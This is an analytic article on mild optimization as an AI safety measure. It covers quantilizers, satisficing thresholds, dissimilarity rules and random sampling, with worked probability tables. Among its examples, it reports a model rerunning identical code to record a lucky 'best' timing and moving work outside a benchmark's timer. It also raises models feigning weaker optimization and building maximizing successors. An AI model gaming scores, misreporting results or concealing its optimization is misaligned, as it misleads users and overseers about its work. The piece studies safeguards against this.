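# Requiring Several Dissimilar Plans and Sampling Among Them as a Form of Mild Optimization

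## Why the highest-scoring plan can be a bad one, and the idea of sampling from several

Requiring several dissimilar plans and sampling among them is a proposed safeguard for automated planners, which are systems that score possible courses of action and return one of them. Examples include a program that schedules power stations and a language model looking for ways to make code run faster. A planner usually returns the plan with the highest score. Under the safeguard, it must produce several plans that are all good enough and that differ from one another, and one is then chosen at random. This is meant to make the chosen plan less extreme, and so less likely to depend on a mistake in the score.

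A plan's proxy score is the number the planner computes and tries to raise. Its true value is how well it gives users what they want, including anything the score leaves out. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists several proxies: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) for code that works. Plans with high proxy scores usually have high true value too. An exploit plan has a high proxy score but a low true value. In an old example that Rogero repeats, a boat in a racing game circles forever collecting bonuses and never finishes the race.

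*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that fixing the score can never fully succeed, because an evaluation measures a limited number of things and the true goal includes more. The argument comes from the economics of employment, where workers shift their effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Calling the problem inevitable is a strong claim to rest on a theoretical model, but the safeguard also assumes that the score has errors and that nobody knows where they are.

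### How a longer search finds the errors

Suppose one in every thousand plans a planner might come up with is an exploit plan. Exploit plans score 100, and ordinary plans score at most 90. The planner picks *n* plans at random and keeps the one with the highest score. It returns an exploit plan whenever the *n* plans include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. With the same scoring method, a longer search raises this probability from about 1% for 10 plans to about 10% for 100, 63% for 1,000, and more than 99.99% for 10,000.

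Random error in the scores can cause a similar problem even without loopholes. The standard illustration comes from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*. Three options each have a true value of zero, and someone estimates each with a random error whose standard deviation is one. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With thirty options, the figure is about 2. In auctions, the same effect is called the winner's curse, because the winning bidder tends to be the one who overestimated most.

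Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the size of the effect when the options do differ in quality. The winner's score is too high, on average, by

*m* × √(*V*(1 − *λ*)),

where *V* is the variance of the score's error, *λ* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real quality, and *m* is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are options (0.85 for three, 1.5 for ten, 3.2 for a thousand). If three quarters of the variation in scores is real, the overestimate is half what it would be for options of equal quality and the same error. It does not go away.

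With bell-shaped noise, the winner tends to be worse than its score suggests, but it is still no worse on average than an option picked at random, and a longer search still helps a little. With exploit plans, a longer search makes the result worse. Most of the worry about extreme optimization concerns exploit plans, though the effect of noise is easier to measure. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions, four attempts per round, and keep the best attempt if it beat the current version on a small test set. When that set had 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on 600 items not used in the selection. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

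In April 2026, Anthropic reported an example in the system card (the document describing a model's tests and risks) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. A user had asked the model to speed up some code. After doing so, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them with names like "grind" and "finalgrind", in which it reran identical code and waited for a favorable timing. In its notes, the model put the stable median at about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds as "NEW BEST". Because every candidate was the same program, this 1.4% improvement was entirely due to luck.

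The system card also describes a real exploit. In a test that scored how fast the model could make a training program run, the model found a function that ran outside the timed part, moved the relevant computation there, and reduced the timed part to looking up the answer. Anthropic left the flagged trials out of the final scores and had people check every trial with a top score, which is a sensible place to look for exploits if the argument above is right.

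In this arithmetic, "harder search" means using a fixed score to judge more candidates, which is not quite the same as having a more capable planner. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues argue in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that smarter systems will be better at finding loopholes, which sounds right, but the record so far is mixed. Rogero cites two comparisons in which more capable models gamed their tests more often, each with one family of models as an exception, and a third in which they did so less. The clearer trend is that the exploits have become more sophisticated.

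### Mild optimization

If searching harder for the best score causes the problem, one answer is mild optimization, which means doing a task well enough without looking for the most extreme way to score on it. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a machine whose job is to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints one car pink and stops, rather than filling galaxies with pink cars or trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

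A machine still has to do some optimization to be useful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a capable enough agent that maximizes a proxy brings about catastrophe, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. It also proves that an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can do better than the status quo by using the right imperfect proxy. The theorem establishes that a level of capability between useless and catastrophic exists, but it doesn't locate that level for a particular machine.

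Putting an upper limit on a machine's goal does not limit the effort it puts into reaching that goal. Suppose a machine gets a score of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that a second pink car earns nothing. The machine is never quite certain that it has succeeded, so it compares plans by their probability of success. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car beats a plan with a 0.999 chance, and the probability can always be raised a little further. The machine might therefore paint a few thousand spare cars in case something happens to the first. Taylor and colleagues describe the same problem in a machine that has orders to make only 1,000 paperclips and spends every resource it can get on making sure that there really are 1,000 and that its sensors aren't faulty.

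A better idea is to put the limit on the plan's expected score and accept any plan with, say, at least a 0.95 chance of success. This is called threshold satisficing. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on what is good enough, and Taylor and colleagues credit the philosopher Nick Bostrom with suggesting the approach for AI. The machine may then stop at the simple plan, because it gets no reward for raising the chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999.

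It may also not stop there. As Arbital points out, a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success clears the 0.95 bar too, however extreme it is. The threshold permits extreme plans without requiring them, and which sort comes out depends entirely on how the planner searches. If easy plans come up first, all is well. Taylor and colleagues give the case where they don't: a clever system has to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability, and the first plan it considers is to make as many as is physically possible. That plan passes. (So might a plan to build a second machine that does maximize.)

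Thresholds don't get rid of overestimation either. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks 2013) showed that anyone who accepts an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold will, on average, have overvalued it. Any filter on a noisy score favors plans whose scores are too high. A threshold does remove the pressure to keep seeking higher scores once a plan passes, but the instructions then need another rule for choosing among the passing plans.

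### The procedure and where the dissimilarity rule goes

The proposal fills that gap with a random draw from a varied set. As a procedure it has four steps:

1. Generate plans and compute the proxy score of each.
2. Discard every plan whose score falls below a fixed threshold. The ones that remain are the acceptable plans.
3. Enforce the dissimilarity rule: put together a shortlist of *k* acceptable plans in which every pair differs by at least a set amount.
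4. Draw one plan at random from the shortlist and carry it out.

The dissimilarity rule needs a plan distance, a number for how different two plans are under some stated measure. Without the rule, a planner that has found one loophole could return five versions of it with trivial changes, and a random draw among them would always select that loophole. With the rule, and an equal chance for each plan on the shortlist, a trick and its near-copies should fill at most one of the *k* places and so have at most a 1/*k* chance of being chosen, provided that the measure rates them as similar. The shortlist could still contain *k* different tricks.

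The random draw has some mathematical support. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) studies best-of-*n*, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is chosen. It compares this with a version that adds random noise to the choice to protect private data. If the score's errors follow a bell curve, the average error in the chosen answer's score grows without limit under best-of-*n* as *n* increases, but with the noise it levels off at the variance of the errors divided by the amount of noise. Neither version requires the answers to be dissimilar, so the result supports only step 4.

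The four steps don't specify where the plans come from, and the rule's effect depends on their source. If they come from a trusted source, such as a collection of things that people have actually done, there is no search and the rule only thins out near-duplicates. If the planner searches for the plans itself, the rule constrains that search. After finding one high-scoring plan, the planner must find another at least a given distance away, and then another. Every plan on the shortlist is then a product of optimization, and the rule makes the planner search regions it might otherwise have ignored.

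Dissimilarity can instead be maximized by adding a measure of it to the score. That measure is a second proxy, and it can have errors like the first. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), which gives language models a bonus in training for varied reasoning, treats this as a practical risk. On hard problems the bonus is much easier to get than a correct answer, so the method caps the bonus and grants it only for correct solutions. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) also seeks variety under a condition on quality. It argues that in ordinary training on human preferences, a model can satisfy the objective while putting nearly all its probability on a narrow group of high-scoring answers.

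These differences are easy to miss if every version is called "diversity". *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point that what a limit on optimization guarantees depends on the quantity it controls. This applies to limits such as capping the number of candidates, softening their ranking and filtering them. A dissimilarity rule controls the distance between plans, which may or may not be related to their true value.

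No single paper appears to have introduced the proposal, or to have stated and tested all four steps under one name. The threshold comes from Simon and Bostrom. The random draw comes from AI researcher Jessica Taylor's 2015 proposal for a quantilizer, an agent that draws from the top fraction of a trusted distribution of plans. Dissimilarity rules come from automated planning and energy modeling. The closest existing proposal to the full method is probably in the essay *How to safely use an optimizer*, which suggests asking a powerful optimizer for any output that clears a threshold and lies in a randomly chosen subset of all outputs. The reasoning is that dangerous, highly optimized outputs are rare, so a small random subset will probably contain none of them and will still contain some harmless output that passes. Unlike the four steps, this method randomizes before the search instead of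 after it, and it uses neither a shortlist nor a dissimilarity rule.

So the evidence has to come from separate cases that each contain some of the steps: simulated quantilizers, planning programs, energy models, molecule generators and language models. These cases don't all use the same baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine whether a procedure appears to help. In the numerical example, a planner that keeps the best of its thousand plans returns an exploit plan 63% of the time. Drawing at random from the top hundred lowers that to about 1%, but drawing at random from all thousand would lower it to 0.1%. Neither comparison measures the effect of the dissimilarity rule, which can be seen only by comparing draws from the same acceptable plans with and without the rule. For each case, we therefore need to know whether the procedure made the planner less likely to carry out an exploit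 plan, and which alternative it was compared with.

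## The quantilizer and its limit on expected harm

A quantilizer ranks the plans in a base distribution, a trusted source of ordinary plans, by proxy score and draws one at random from the top fraction *q*. Jessica Taylor set out the idea in *Quantilizers*, a 2016 workshop paper, and proved that however wrong the score is, the expected harm from a quantilizer's plan is at most 1/*q* times that from an ordinary plan. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes the agent as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The four-step procedure borrows the random draw, but whether it also gets the protection depends on how the proof works.

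### Definition

Write *γ*(*a*) for the probability of plan *a* under the base distribution and *U*(*a*) for its proxy score. The base distribution might be the plans that people would carry out, weighted by how often they would choose each one. To build a *q*-quantilizer, rank the plans from the highest score down and add up their base probabilities until the total reaches *q*. Let *H* be the total base probability of the plans that score strictly higher than *a*, and *T* the total for the plans that tie with *a*, including *a* itself. The quantilizer picks *a* with probability

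- *P*(*a*) = *γ*(*a*)/*q* if *H* + *T* ≤ *q*, so that *a* lies wholly inside the top fraction,
- *P*(*a*) = 0 if *H* ≥ *q*, so that *a* lies wholly outside it,
- *P*(*a*) = (*γ*(*a*)/*T*) × (*q* − *H*)/*q* if the cutoff runs through the plans that tie with *a*.

With *q* = 1, the quantilizer simply imitates the base distribution. As *q* shrinks toward zero, it becomes a maximizer. The parameter *q* measures probability, not the number of plans, so a thousand strange plans that people almost never choose can take up less of the top tenth than one common plan.

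Suppose programmers do one of four things when they have to speed up a program. A plan's hidden harm is the amount by which its proxy score overstates its true value.

| Plan | Base probability | Proxy score | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the code | 60% | 2 | 0 |
| Store repeated results | 25% | 20 | 0 |
| Rewrite the slow loop | 14% | 40 | 0 |
| Move the work outside the timer | 1% | 99 | 100 |

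The last plan is an exploit plan with a true value of −1, and a maximizer picks it every time. A 0.1-quantilizer fills its top tenth with the exploit plan (1%) and part of the rewrite (9%). After division by 0.1, the exploit plan has a 10% chance and the rewrite 90%. Other values of *q* give these results:

| *q* | Chance of the exploit plan | Expected proxy score | Expected hidden cost | Expected true value |
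|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 12.8 | 1 | 11.8 |
| 0.4 | 2.5% | 29.0 | 2.5 | 26.5 |
| 0.15 | 6.7% | 43.9 | 6.7 | 37.3 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 45.9 | 10 | 35.9 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 69.5 | 50 | 19.5 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 99 | 100 | −1 |

The proxy score rises all the way down the table, but true value rises at first and then collapses. A user who could see only the proxy score would have no warning of the collapse.

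### Why expected harm grows at most 1/*q* times

The proof is short. The quantilizer gives each plan a probability of *γ*(*a*)/*q*, or part of that, or zero. So for every plan,

*P*(*a*) ≤ *γ*(*a*)/*q*.

A plan's amplification is the ratio *P*(*a*)/*γ*(*a*), the number of times likelier it has become than it was under the base distribution. No plan's amplification can exceed 1/*q*. Now let *c*(*a*) be the hidden cost of plan *a*, which may be any number from zero up. In the quantilizer's expected cost, swapping each *P*(*a*) for *γ*(*a*)/*q*, which is at least as large, can only raise the sum:

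Σ *P*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (*γ*(*a*)/*q*)*c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) Σ *γ*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The right-hand side is the base distribution's expected cost divided by *q*. In MIRI's figures, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. In the example, the only costly plan is also the top-scoring one, so the expected hidden cost rises from 1 under the base distribution to 10 under the 0.1-quantilizer, which is exactly the limit.

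The bound holds whichever plans are harmful, so nobody has to find the exploits first. If *c* is 1 for plans that cause a particular disaster and 0 for the rest, the bound limits the probability of that disaster. If ordinary plans cause it one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer causes it at most one time in ten thousand. A maximizer has no such limit, because it always chooses the top-scoring plan, even one with a base probability of one in a trillion. The same arithmetic gives the earlier figure of about 1%, since drawing from the top hundred of a thousand plans makes each of those hundred ten times as likely to be chosen.

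But the bound only limits expected harm relative to that of ordinary plans. If one ordinary plan in a hundred is disastrous, a 0.01-quantilizer may pick a disaster every time without violating the bound.

MIRI's summary gives the example of a system that has to reduce cancer rates and could do so by raising the rate of some other fatal illness. Hardly anyone would choose that plan, so its base probability is tiny and stays small after amplification. A quantilizer will also rarely use the satisficer's loophole of building a second machine that maximizes, provided that doing so is rare under the base distribution. However, *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, notes that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep the quantilizing rule when it modifies itself or builds new agents. The bound still caps the chance of building a maximizer at 1/*q* times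 the base rate. That is reassuring for a task like baking, but much less so for one in software engineering, where people write optimizing programs all the time.

### The sense in which the quantilizer is optimal

Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee gets a higher expected proxy score. The argument has two parts.

If an agent gives some plan *a* a probability above *γ*(*a*)/*q*, an opponent who sees the agent's probabilities can choose a cost function that puts all the cost on that plan. The agent's expected cost is then more than 1/*q* times the base distribution's. To guarantee the limit for every possible cost function, the agent must therefore keep the probability of every plan *a* at or below *γ*(*a*)/*q*.

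A quantilizer maximizes the expected score under those caps by giving the highest-scoring plan as much probability as its cap allows, then doing the same for the next best plan, and so on until all the probability is assigned.

The opponent is a device for handling ignorance, and a fairly reasonable one, since a hard search for high scores has much the same effect. Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, uses it to rule out maximizing the proxy score minus a penalty for unusual plans. An agent that does this still settles on one plan. If that plan has a base probability of one in a million, its amplification is a million, and the opponent can put all the cost there. In a continuous space of plans, amplification has no limit. This is a good argument for making the final choice at random, because when ordinary behavior is spread over many plans, an agent that always picks the same one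 can't have a low amplification.

The same mathematics gives a lower bound on expected true value. If the proxy score overstates true value by at most *k* on average over ordinary plans, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected proxy score minus *k*/*q*. An agent could compute this bound for each *q*, use the *q* with the highest bound, and do nothing if every bound is below zero.

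The argument so far assumes that hidden costs are never negative, meaning that the score may miss harms but doesn't miss benefits. Carey shows that if unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, and only their average over ordinary plans is known, then no quantilizer with *q* below 1 has any lower bound on its true value, and pure imitation is the only safe choice. Suppose half of all ordinary plans have an unmeasured effect of +1,000 and half have one of −1,000, so that the average is zero. If the bad half scores higher, a 0.5-quantilizer always picks a bad plan. If only harms are counted, the base distribution's expected cost is 500 and the quantilizer's is 1,000, so Taylor's bound holds but gives no useful protection. MIRI lists this case among the known weaknesses. It may not be unusual, since the long-run effects of an ordinary action could well be large in either direction.

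Even where the assumption holds, Carey thinks that imitation will beat quantilization for many proxy scores. Halving *q* doubles the limit on expected harm, and the gain in score makes up for this only if some plans are both fairly common and much better than average, like the rewritten loop in the example. Carey left the question of real tasks to experiments, and later helped run some in simulation.

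### Many small draws in one long task

A robot or a trading program makes thousands of choices, and quantilizing each choice separately is very different from quantilizing the whole plan.

In a two-round game, the player names a number between 0 and 1 each round and scores that number. The base distribution makes every number equally likely. If the player quantilizes each round separately with *q* = 1/8, both numbers fall between 0.875 and 1. Under the base distribution, that happens with probability 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64, so each such pair becomes 64 times as likely. If the player instead quantilizes over pairs, the draw comes from the eighth of all pairs that add up to at least 1.5. Each of these becomes 8 times as likely, which is the guarantee's limit of 1/*q*.

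With *T* separate draws, the amplification of a whole sequence can reach (1/*q*)^*T*. This limit is about a million for twenty draws from the top half, and ten billion for ten draws from the top tenth. Keeping the amplification of a hundred-step plan down to 100 would require a *q* of about 0.955 at each step. The agent could then discard only the worst 4.5% of its options at each step, so it would barely optimize.

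Whether this matters depends on how the harm arises. If the total harm is the sum of separate harms from each step, the old bound still holds, because each step's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times its base value, and so is the total. The bound fails when steps that are harmless individually cause harm in combination. In a deliberately strange example from Taylor, a trading program decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and the base distribution makes each equally likely. Another computer records the decisions as ones and zeros and, after a million minutes, runs the result as a program. The trading program could spell out a hostile AI this way. Each decision is only twice as likely as under the base distribution, so adding up the steps would put the trader's expected harm at no more than twice that of a coin flip. Drawing each decision separately wouldn't actually produce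 that sequence, but the example shows the danger of assuming that harms add up.

Quantilizing over whole plans avoids the problem but requires the agent to settle everything in advance, before it sees how the world responds to its actions. In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy worked out a version for this setting, one of the follow-ups listed in *Quantilization*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong. Kosoy uses a Markov decision process, the standard model of a task in which an agent moves between states, each action changes the odds of the next state, and each state gives a reward. A reference policy replaces the base distribution. This policy is a rule for acting that users trust, such as the way a person would behave. The hidden cost is an unknown penalty on each state, which adds up over time.

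The agent then looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result against an opponent who chooses the penalties. The opponent does best by loading the whole penalty onto the state whose share of the agent's time has grown the most compared with the reference policy. So the agent should maximize

(expected reward) − *η* × (the largest ratio, over all states, of the agent's share of time there to the reference policy's share),

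where *η* is the average hidden penalty under the reference policy. This is the floor from before, with *η* in place of *k* and the ratio in place of 1/*q*. Suppose a human driver spends 2% of the time on the hard shoulder and the agent's policy would spend 10% there. That is a ratio of five, and the agent has to earn enough extra reward to pay for it.

Kosoy proved that if future rewards are discounted at a constant rate, the best policy can depend only on the current state, and a computer can find it in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the number of states. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose at random. The method needs the probability of every transition between states, and it still assumes that penalties attach to states and add up. One could handle the trading example by making the recorded file part of the state, since the harm would then attach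 to a state that the reference policy almost never reaches. However, the number of states would become astronomical, and the computation would no longer be manageable.

Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, suggests drawing a plan one step at a time instead. Each step's probabilities depend on the steps already drawn and are set so that every complete plan is as likely as it would be under whole-plan quantilizing, which keeps the original guarantee. The hard part is calculating the first step's probabilities, because they depend on how good all the possible continuations are.

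### How selective the draw can safely be

*Embedded Agency* describes the level of risk as a knob. Turning it up seems to improve performance, but the danger also grows until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. The second table above shows the same pattern. Someone has to choose *q*, and a smaller *q* will always give a better proxy score.

Gillen proposes setting *q* according to how reliable users know the score to be. They test the score on cases held back from training and calculate an upper limit on its average error for ordinary plans. The agent then considers every true goal consistent with this limit and sets the probability of choosing each plan to get the best worst-case result. If the limit is on the average distance between proxy score and true value, as in an earlier proof by Taylor, the best probabilities are always those of a quantilizer. With Gillen's more detailed limit,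 they sometimes also exclude the very highest-scoring plans, where the estimates are noisiest.

The four-plan example shows how strongly the answer depends on this knowledge. If users can be sure that the average overstatement is at most 1, the best *q* is 0.15 and the floor is about 37. If they can be sure only that it's at most 10, the best *q* is 0.4 and the floor is about 4. Provable limits on error tend to be loose. Gillen cites a limit of about 16% for a program that reads handwritten digits, whose true error is estimated at 1.8%. Gillen concedes that the method would hold back a system's abilities until methods for learning human values get much better, and that people would be tempted to bypass it. The method also offers little help in situations that never occurred in the training data.

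*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies how far selection can go before it stops helping. It uses a simple model in which the proxy score equals the true value plus an error independent of that value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang keep the top fraction of candidates by proxy score and examine true value within that group. A quantilizer draws from this same group, so their curves show how its expected true value changes as *q* falls.

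Their rule of thumb for errors with a thick tail, meaning that very large errors are not that rare, is to keep at least a fraction √(1/*ρ*² − 1) of the candidates, where *ρ* is the overall correlation between proxy score and true value. By this rule, even a high correlation of 0.9 requires keeping at least the top 48% of candidates, and a correlation of 0.99 requires keeping at least the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

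These figures are much too gloomy if errors follow a bell curve. In that case El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation inside the selected group fades extremely slowly, and their approximate limit for a correlation of 0.99 works out at about one candidate in fifty billion, compared with 14% under the rule of thumb. The shape of the error matters more than its size:

- With exponential errors and a true value that has a maximum, true value climbs to a plateau, and further selection neither helps nor hurts.
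- With power-law errors, which have a thicker tail, it rises and then falls back to what a candidate picked without any selection would give.
- When true value also follows a power law, the thicker tail wins. Extreme selection works very well if true value has the thicker tail and backfires if the error does.

In one of the power-law cases, the damage starts only when selection keeps about one candidate in four million. If the error can depend on true value, as it does with deliberate exploits, true value can fall without limit.

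El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation program whose test underestimated how addictive its content would be. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the test score and the true result had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest test score had a true result of 986, while the best available was 56,539. They didn't test whether a random draw from the top fraction would have done better.

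In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) build on results like these to argue that developers of general-purpose AI can't find out in advance where more optimization becomes harmful, and so need a principled limit on it. Taylor's bound looks like a candidate because it holds for any shape of error. But it needs the average hidden harm of ordinary plans to be small, and thick tails make that average hard to measure. If one ordinary plan in a million causes a billion units of hidden harm, the average is 1,000 units, yet someone who inspects a thousand plans will almost certainly see nothing wrong.

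The four-step procedure uses a fixed threshold instead of a fraction. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyzes an agent of this type. The agent explores until it has visited every state at least once, picks a state at random from those whose observed reward clears the threshold, goes there and stays. Some states are corrupt, meaning that they display the wrong reward. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall gets close to zero when the corrupt share of states is small. Visiting every state first is fine in a small simulated world but dangerous where some states are irreversible. In general, drawing from the base distribution among plans that pass a threshold is the same as quantilizing with *q* equal to the share of ordinary plans that pass. If one in ten passes, the amplification is 10, and if one in a million passes, it is a million. A threshold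 alone therefore doesn't fix the amount of optimization, and users would also have to know how often ordinary plans meet it.

### The base distribution, rare solutions and the price of sampling

Nobody can write down a trusted base distribution, so *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) considers substituting a language model trained on human writing and asking it to describe how a good person would carry out the task. But the model may portray someone who only thinks of themselves as good. A small *q* makes this problem worse because it favors text that is unlikely under the model, and unlikely text about a brilliant biologist might include the output of a deceptive AI posing as one. The proof of the limit on expected harm takes the base distribution as given. If the model assigns a harmful plan a thousand times the probability that real people would, the quantilizer can multiply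 that inflated probability by up to 1/*q*.

A reader who replied to Jermyn considered an unsafe training distribution a more serious problem than the statistical trade-off between selection and safety. They added that a quantilizer is supposed to be safer than a maximizer, but doesn't have to be safer than the model it samples from. That seems right, though being safer than a maximizer is a modest standard.

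Good plans may also be very rare. A typical person asked to solve an open problem in quantum chemistry will fail, and so will a quantilizer with a large *q*. If only one ordinary attempt in a billion succeeds, a quantilizer must make successful attempts nearly a billion times more likely to have a good chance of success, and the guarantee against harm is then almost useless. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the same extent that it is more powerful.

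I think that's accurate about the guarantee and too harsh about the likely outcome.

How often a quantilizer picks an exploit plan depends on how common exploits are compared with good plans among the high scorers. If one ordinary plan in a million is an excellent solution, and one in a hundred million is an exploit that scores even higher, then a quantilizer with a *q* of one in a million picks an exploit only 1% of the time. The bound alone does not guarantee this, because it allows for the case in which all the high scorers are exploits.

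If the cutoff *q* is too large, the draw includes so many mediocre plans that the result is mediocre, and if it is too small, only plans that exploit the proxy score may be left. One variant keeps every plan whose proxy score is within a set margin of the best, which removes the mediocre plans but makes it more likely that all the remaining ones are exploits. If a high score is possible only through an exploit, no cutoff helps, and the users need a better way to score plans.

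MIRI's summary mentions a partial solution called targeted impact, which requires the quantilizer to have a low impact only within a restricted domain. Users might then get more of the benefits of maximizing without a proportional rise in harm. Jermyn couldn't see where the improvement would come from, since the algorithm looked unchanged.

The simplest way to approximate a quantilizer is best-of-*n* sampling, which draws about 1/*q* plans from the base distribution and keeps the best, so a smaller *q* takes more computation. This method has the same cap on amplification, because a plan can be chosen only if it is among the *n* samples, and the chance of that is at most *n* times its base probability. The approximation is slightly loose, since about 37% of the time none of the samples comes from the top 1/*n* of the distribution. *Explained simply quantilizers*, a forum discussion, recommends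 this kind of sampling for anyone who trusts a language model that has had no reinforcement learning (training by reward) to predict what safe behavior looks like.

Jermyn objects that this gains very little. Measured in bits, where one bit means halving the field of candidates, the selection amounts to log₂(1/*q*). A thousand samples give about ten bits, and an eleventh bit takes another thousand samples. A developer who wants better results would probably do better to train a larger model for longer. The reader who replied to Jermyn suggested training a second model on the filtered samples, so that the sampling has to be done only once, and Gillen proposes a training objective whose ideal solution is the mild optimizer itself. Neither proposal guarantees that the trained model keeps to the cap. Gillen raises the possibility that a model trained this way would pretend to optimize less strongly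 than it does. A participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, describes how to train a quantilizer as an open problem, and LessWrong's entry calls the design more of a theoretical tool than something practical to build.

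## How a dissimilarity rule changes the chance of a bad plan

Suppose one ordinary plan in ten scores well enough to be acceptable, and the acceptable plans fall into three families. A family is a group of plans so alike that the dissimilarity rule allows only one of them on the shortlist. These numbers are made up, and the results are calculated from them.

| Family | Base probability | Share of acceptable plans | Hidden cost |
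|---|---|---|---|
| Common honest plans | 0.070 | 70% | 0 |
| Less common honest plans | 0.029 | 29% | 0 |
| Exploit plans | 0.001 | 1% | 1,000 |

The exploit plans have the highest proxy scores. Four ways of choosing a plan then give very different results:

| Procedure | Chance of an exploit plan | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| Draw from the base distribution | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1% | 10 |
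| Shortlist with one plan per family, equal chances | 33% | 333 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 1,000 |

Whether the rule helps depends on what it replaces. If the planner would otherwise fill all three places with versions of the same exploit, the rule cuts the chance of choosing an exploit from 100% to one in three. But an exploit is about 33 times as likely under the rule as under the quantilizer, because the rule gives a family with 1% of the acceptable plans the same weight as a family with 70% of them.

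One repair is to weight the final draw by how common each family is, which brings the chance of an exploit back down to 1%. But anyone who knows those weights could have used a quantilizer instead. The planner would also have to pick each family's representative at random, in proportion to base probability. If it took the top scorer from each family, a single plan in the common family could have a 70% chance of being carried out, however rare that plan was.

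### Filtering a quantilizer's draws

The rule raises the chance of a bad plan much less if it can only choose among plans that a quantilizer has already drawn. Suppose the 0.1-quantilizer draws 20 plans, the rule keeps one from each family represented, and the final draw picks uniformly among those kept. The 20 plans include at least one exploit with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 0.18. When they do, they almost always include both honest families too, so the final draw picks an exploit about a third of the time. The overall chance of an exploit is therefore about 0.06, six times that of the plain quantilizer but less than a fifth of that for the three-family shortlist.

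The result gets worse as the number of draws grows:

| Quantilizer draws | Chance that an exploit enters the pool | Chance that it wins | Upper limit on its chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1.8% | 5% |
| 20 | 18% | 6.1% | 20% |
| 100 | 63% | 21% | 100% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 33% | 100% |

The filter has no effect with two draws, because choosing between two families is the same as choosing between the two draws. With a thousand draws, every family is almost certain to appear, so the procedure becomes equivalent to the three-family shortlist.

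The last column comes from a general limit, which extends the cap on best-of-*n* sampling. Let *X*₁, …, *Xₙ* be the quantilizer's draws and *Y* the plan that the procedure finally returns. *Y* has to be one of the draws, and each draw is plan *a* with probability at most *γ*(*a*)/*q*, so

*P*(*Y* = *a*) ≤ *P*(*X*₁ = *a*) + … + *P*(*Xₙ* = *a*) ≤ *nγ*(*a*)/*q*.

Amplification therefore never exceeds *n*/*q*, and the expected hidden cost never exceeds *n*/*q* times that of the base distribution. The proof doesn't depend on distance, so the limit holds even if the plan distance is badly designed or the filter always picks the worst plan in the pool.

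The limit on amplification is effectively the number of ordinary plans the whole procedure had to go through. Finding one plan in the top tenth takes ten ordinary plans on average, so finding 20 takes about 200, and the limit is also 200.

Statisticians have studied the same situation. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) examines how closely one can imitate a distribution by choosing among *n* independent draws from another, using any selection rule. Exactly reproducing a distribution that makes some outcomes *M* times likelier takes on the order of *M* draws, and more if failures must be rare. A filter designed to amplify certain outcomes can therefore get fairly close to the limit. In the example, a filter that always kept the highest scorer of the 20 would return an exploit 18% of the time, against a limit of 20%.

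One reassuring result is the lower bound in *Uniform Race* (Shin, Jun and Pang, 2026), which rests on the fact that no algorithm can return an item that is missing from all the draws. A bad plan with a 1% chance per draw is missing from all 20 draws 82% of the time, and the filter cannot add it afterwards.

Still, a limit of 200 is a weak guarantee if ordinary plans are at all dangerous. A user who wants variety and a stricter limit could sample 20 plans directly from the base distribution, discard those that fail the threshold, and then apply the dissimilarity rule. This limits amplification to 20, so the exploit's chance is at most 2%. But about 12% of the time, none of the 20 plans passes and the machine has no plan to carry out.

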